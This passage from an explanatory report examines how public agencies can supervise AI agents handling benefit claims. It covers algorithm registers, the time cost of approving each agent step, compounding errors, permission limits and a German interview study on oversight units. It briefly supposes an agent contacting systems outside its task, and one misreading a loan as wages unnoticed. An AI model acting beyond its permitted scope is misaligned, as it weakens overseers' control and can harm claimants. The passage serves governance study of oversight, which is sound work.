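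The Dutch national register includes older rule-based software, such as the Social Insurance Bank's system from 1990, and has a field for human intervention. Dutch cities publish registers too. The one studied by de Troya and colleagues listed 18 systems in use and two that the city had withdrawn. They ranged from a low-risk tool for monitoring dumped rubbish, which the city had stopped using, to Avola, which the city rates as high-risk. As with the American inventory, the description of Avola's caseworkers comes from the agency that employs them, and it includes no override rate or time per case.

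None of these registers can yet show whether people are being removed. They would need to record the same information about the same system each year, including the share of cases a person decided and how often that person changed the result. The best long-run evidence comes from histories of particular agencies, such as the Dutch student grants office, which took about twenty years to remove its caseworkers.

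### Supervising agents

AI agents make it harder to say whether a person is involved, because an agent may take dozens of steps on a single case. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to process a benefit claim, such as looking up wages, writing to an employer and updating a record. If an official spends 30 seconds approving each step, the approvals take 20 minutes. If the official could have processed the claim alone in 25 minutes, the agent saves only five minutes.

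Checking only the result is faster, but small error rates add up. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, all 40 steps will be right in only 67% of claims. Figures published by Veterans Affairs show a similar effect on a smaller scale. FedTech reports that the department was 94% accurate on individual issues but only 83% accurate on whole claims, which is what one would expect if each claim contained about three issues. The department also cut its average processing time from 141 days to 81, with help from a system called Automated Decision Support. However, these results come from software that assists claims staff, not from an agent working alone.

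Instead of approving each step, an institution can limit the agent beforehand and inspect its records afterwards. Darapaneni and colleagues divide an agent's authority into what data it can read, what it may infer, which tools it can use and which actions it may take. A benefit agency might let an agent read wage records, write to employers and increase a payment, but not stop one. Ordinary access controls cover only what data the agent can read, so an agent allowed to read a bank statement also needs a rule about what it may do after reading it.

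Rojas, the Agriculture Department manager, wants agents with "minimal privileges, minimal role" and continuous monitoring of the networks they use. These measures would help catch an agent that contacted a system outside its task, but only someone who understood benefit claims would notice if an agent stayed within its permissions and mistook a loan for wages.

Public agencies may not be organised to supervise agentic AI continuously. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six officials from six German federal, state and local agencies. The officials described separate data protection and security units that could veto a project. These units reviewed projects when they started or changed, but generally did not supervise them after approval. Some project teams scaled back their plans before review to avoid a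 long argument.

Schmitz and colleagues conclude that an AI agent produces too many events for a separate unit to handle, so the departments that use it must take over much of the supervision. But the interviewees said that staff there already had heavy workloads and few digital skills, and tended to see supervising software as a burden. The study is based on interviews with only six officials, all of whom the first author recruited through an AI course he coordinated. The interviews covered existing arrangements for digital projects, so the account of how agencies would supervise agents is a prediction.

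An agency could still keep a person at the step that does the most harm. In the example, the agent would complete its other steps alone, and an official would have to approve any proposal to stop a payment. The official would then have one approval to make instead of 40, and time to do it properly. However, the official would be judging a file put together by the agent. If the agent never opened a letter explaining the loan, the file might look complete without it. The official therefore needs a record of what the agent read and skipped, and enough experience of deciding claims to recognise that something is missing. An agency that has agents handle all its ordinary claims will have to find another way to give new officials that experience.
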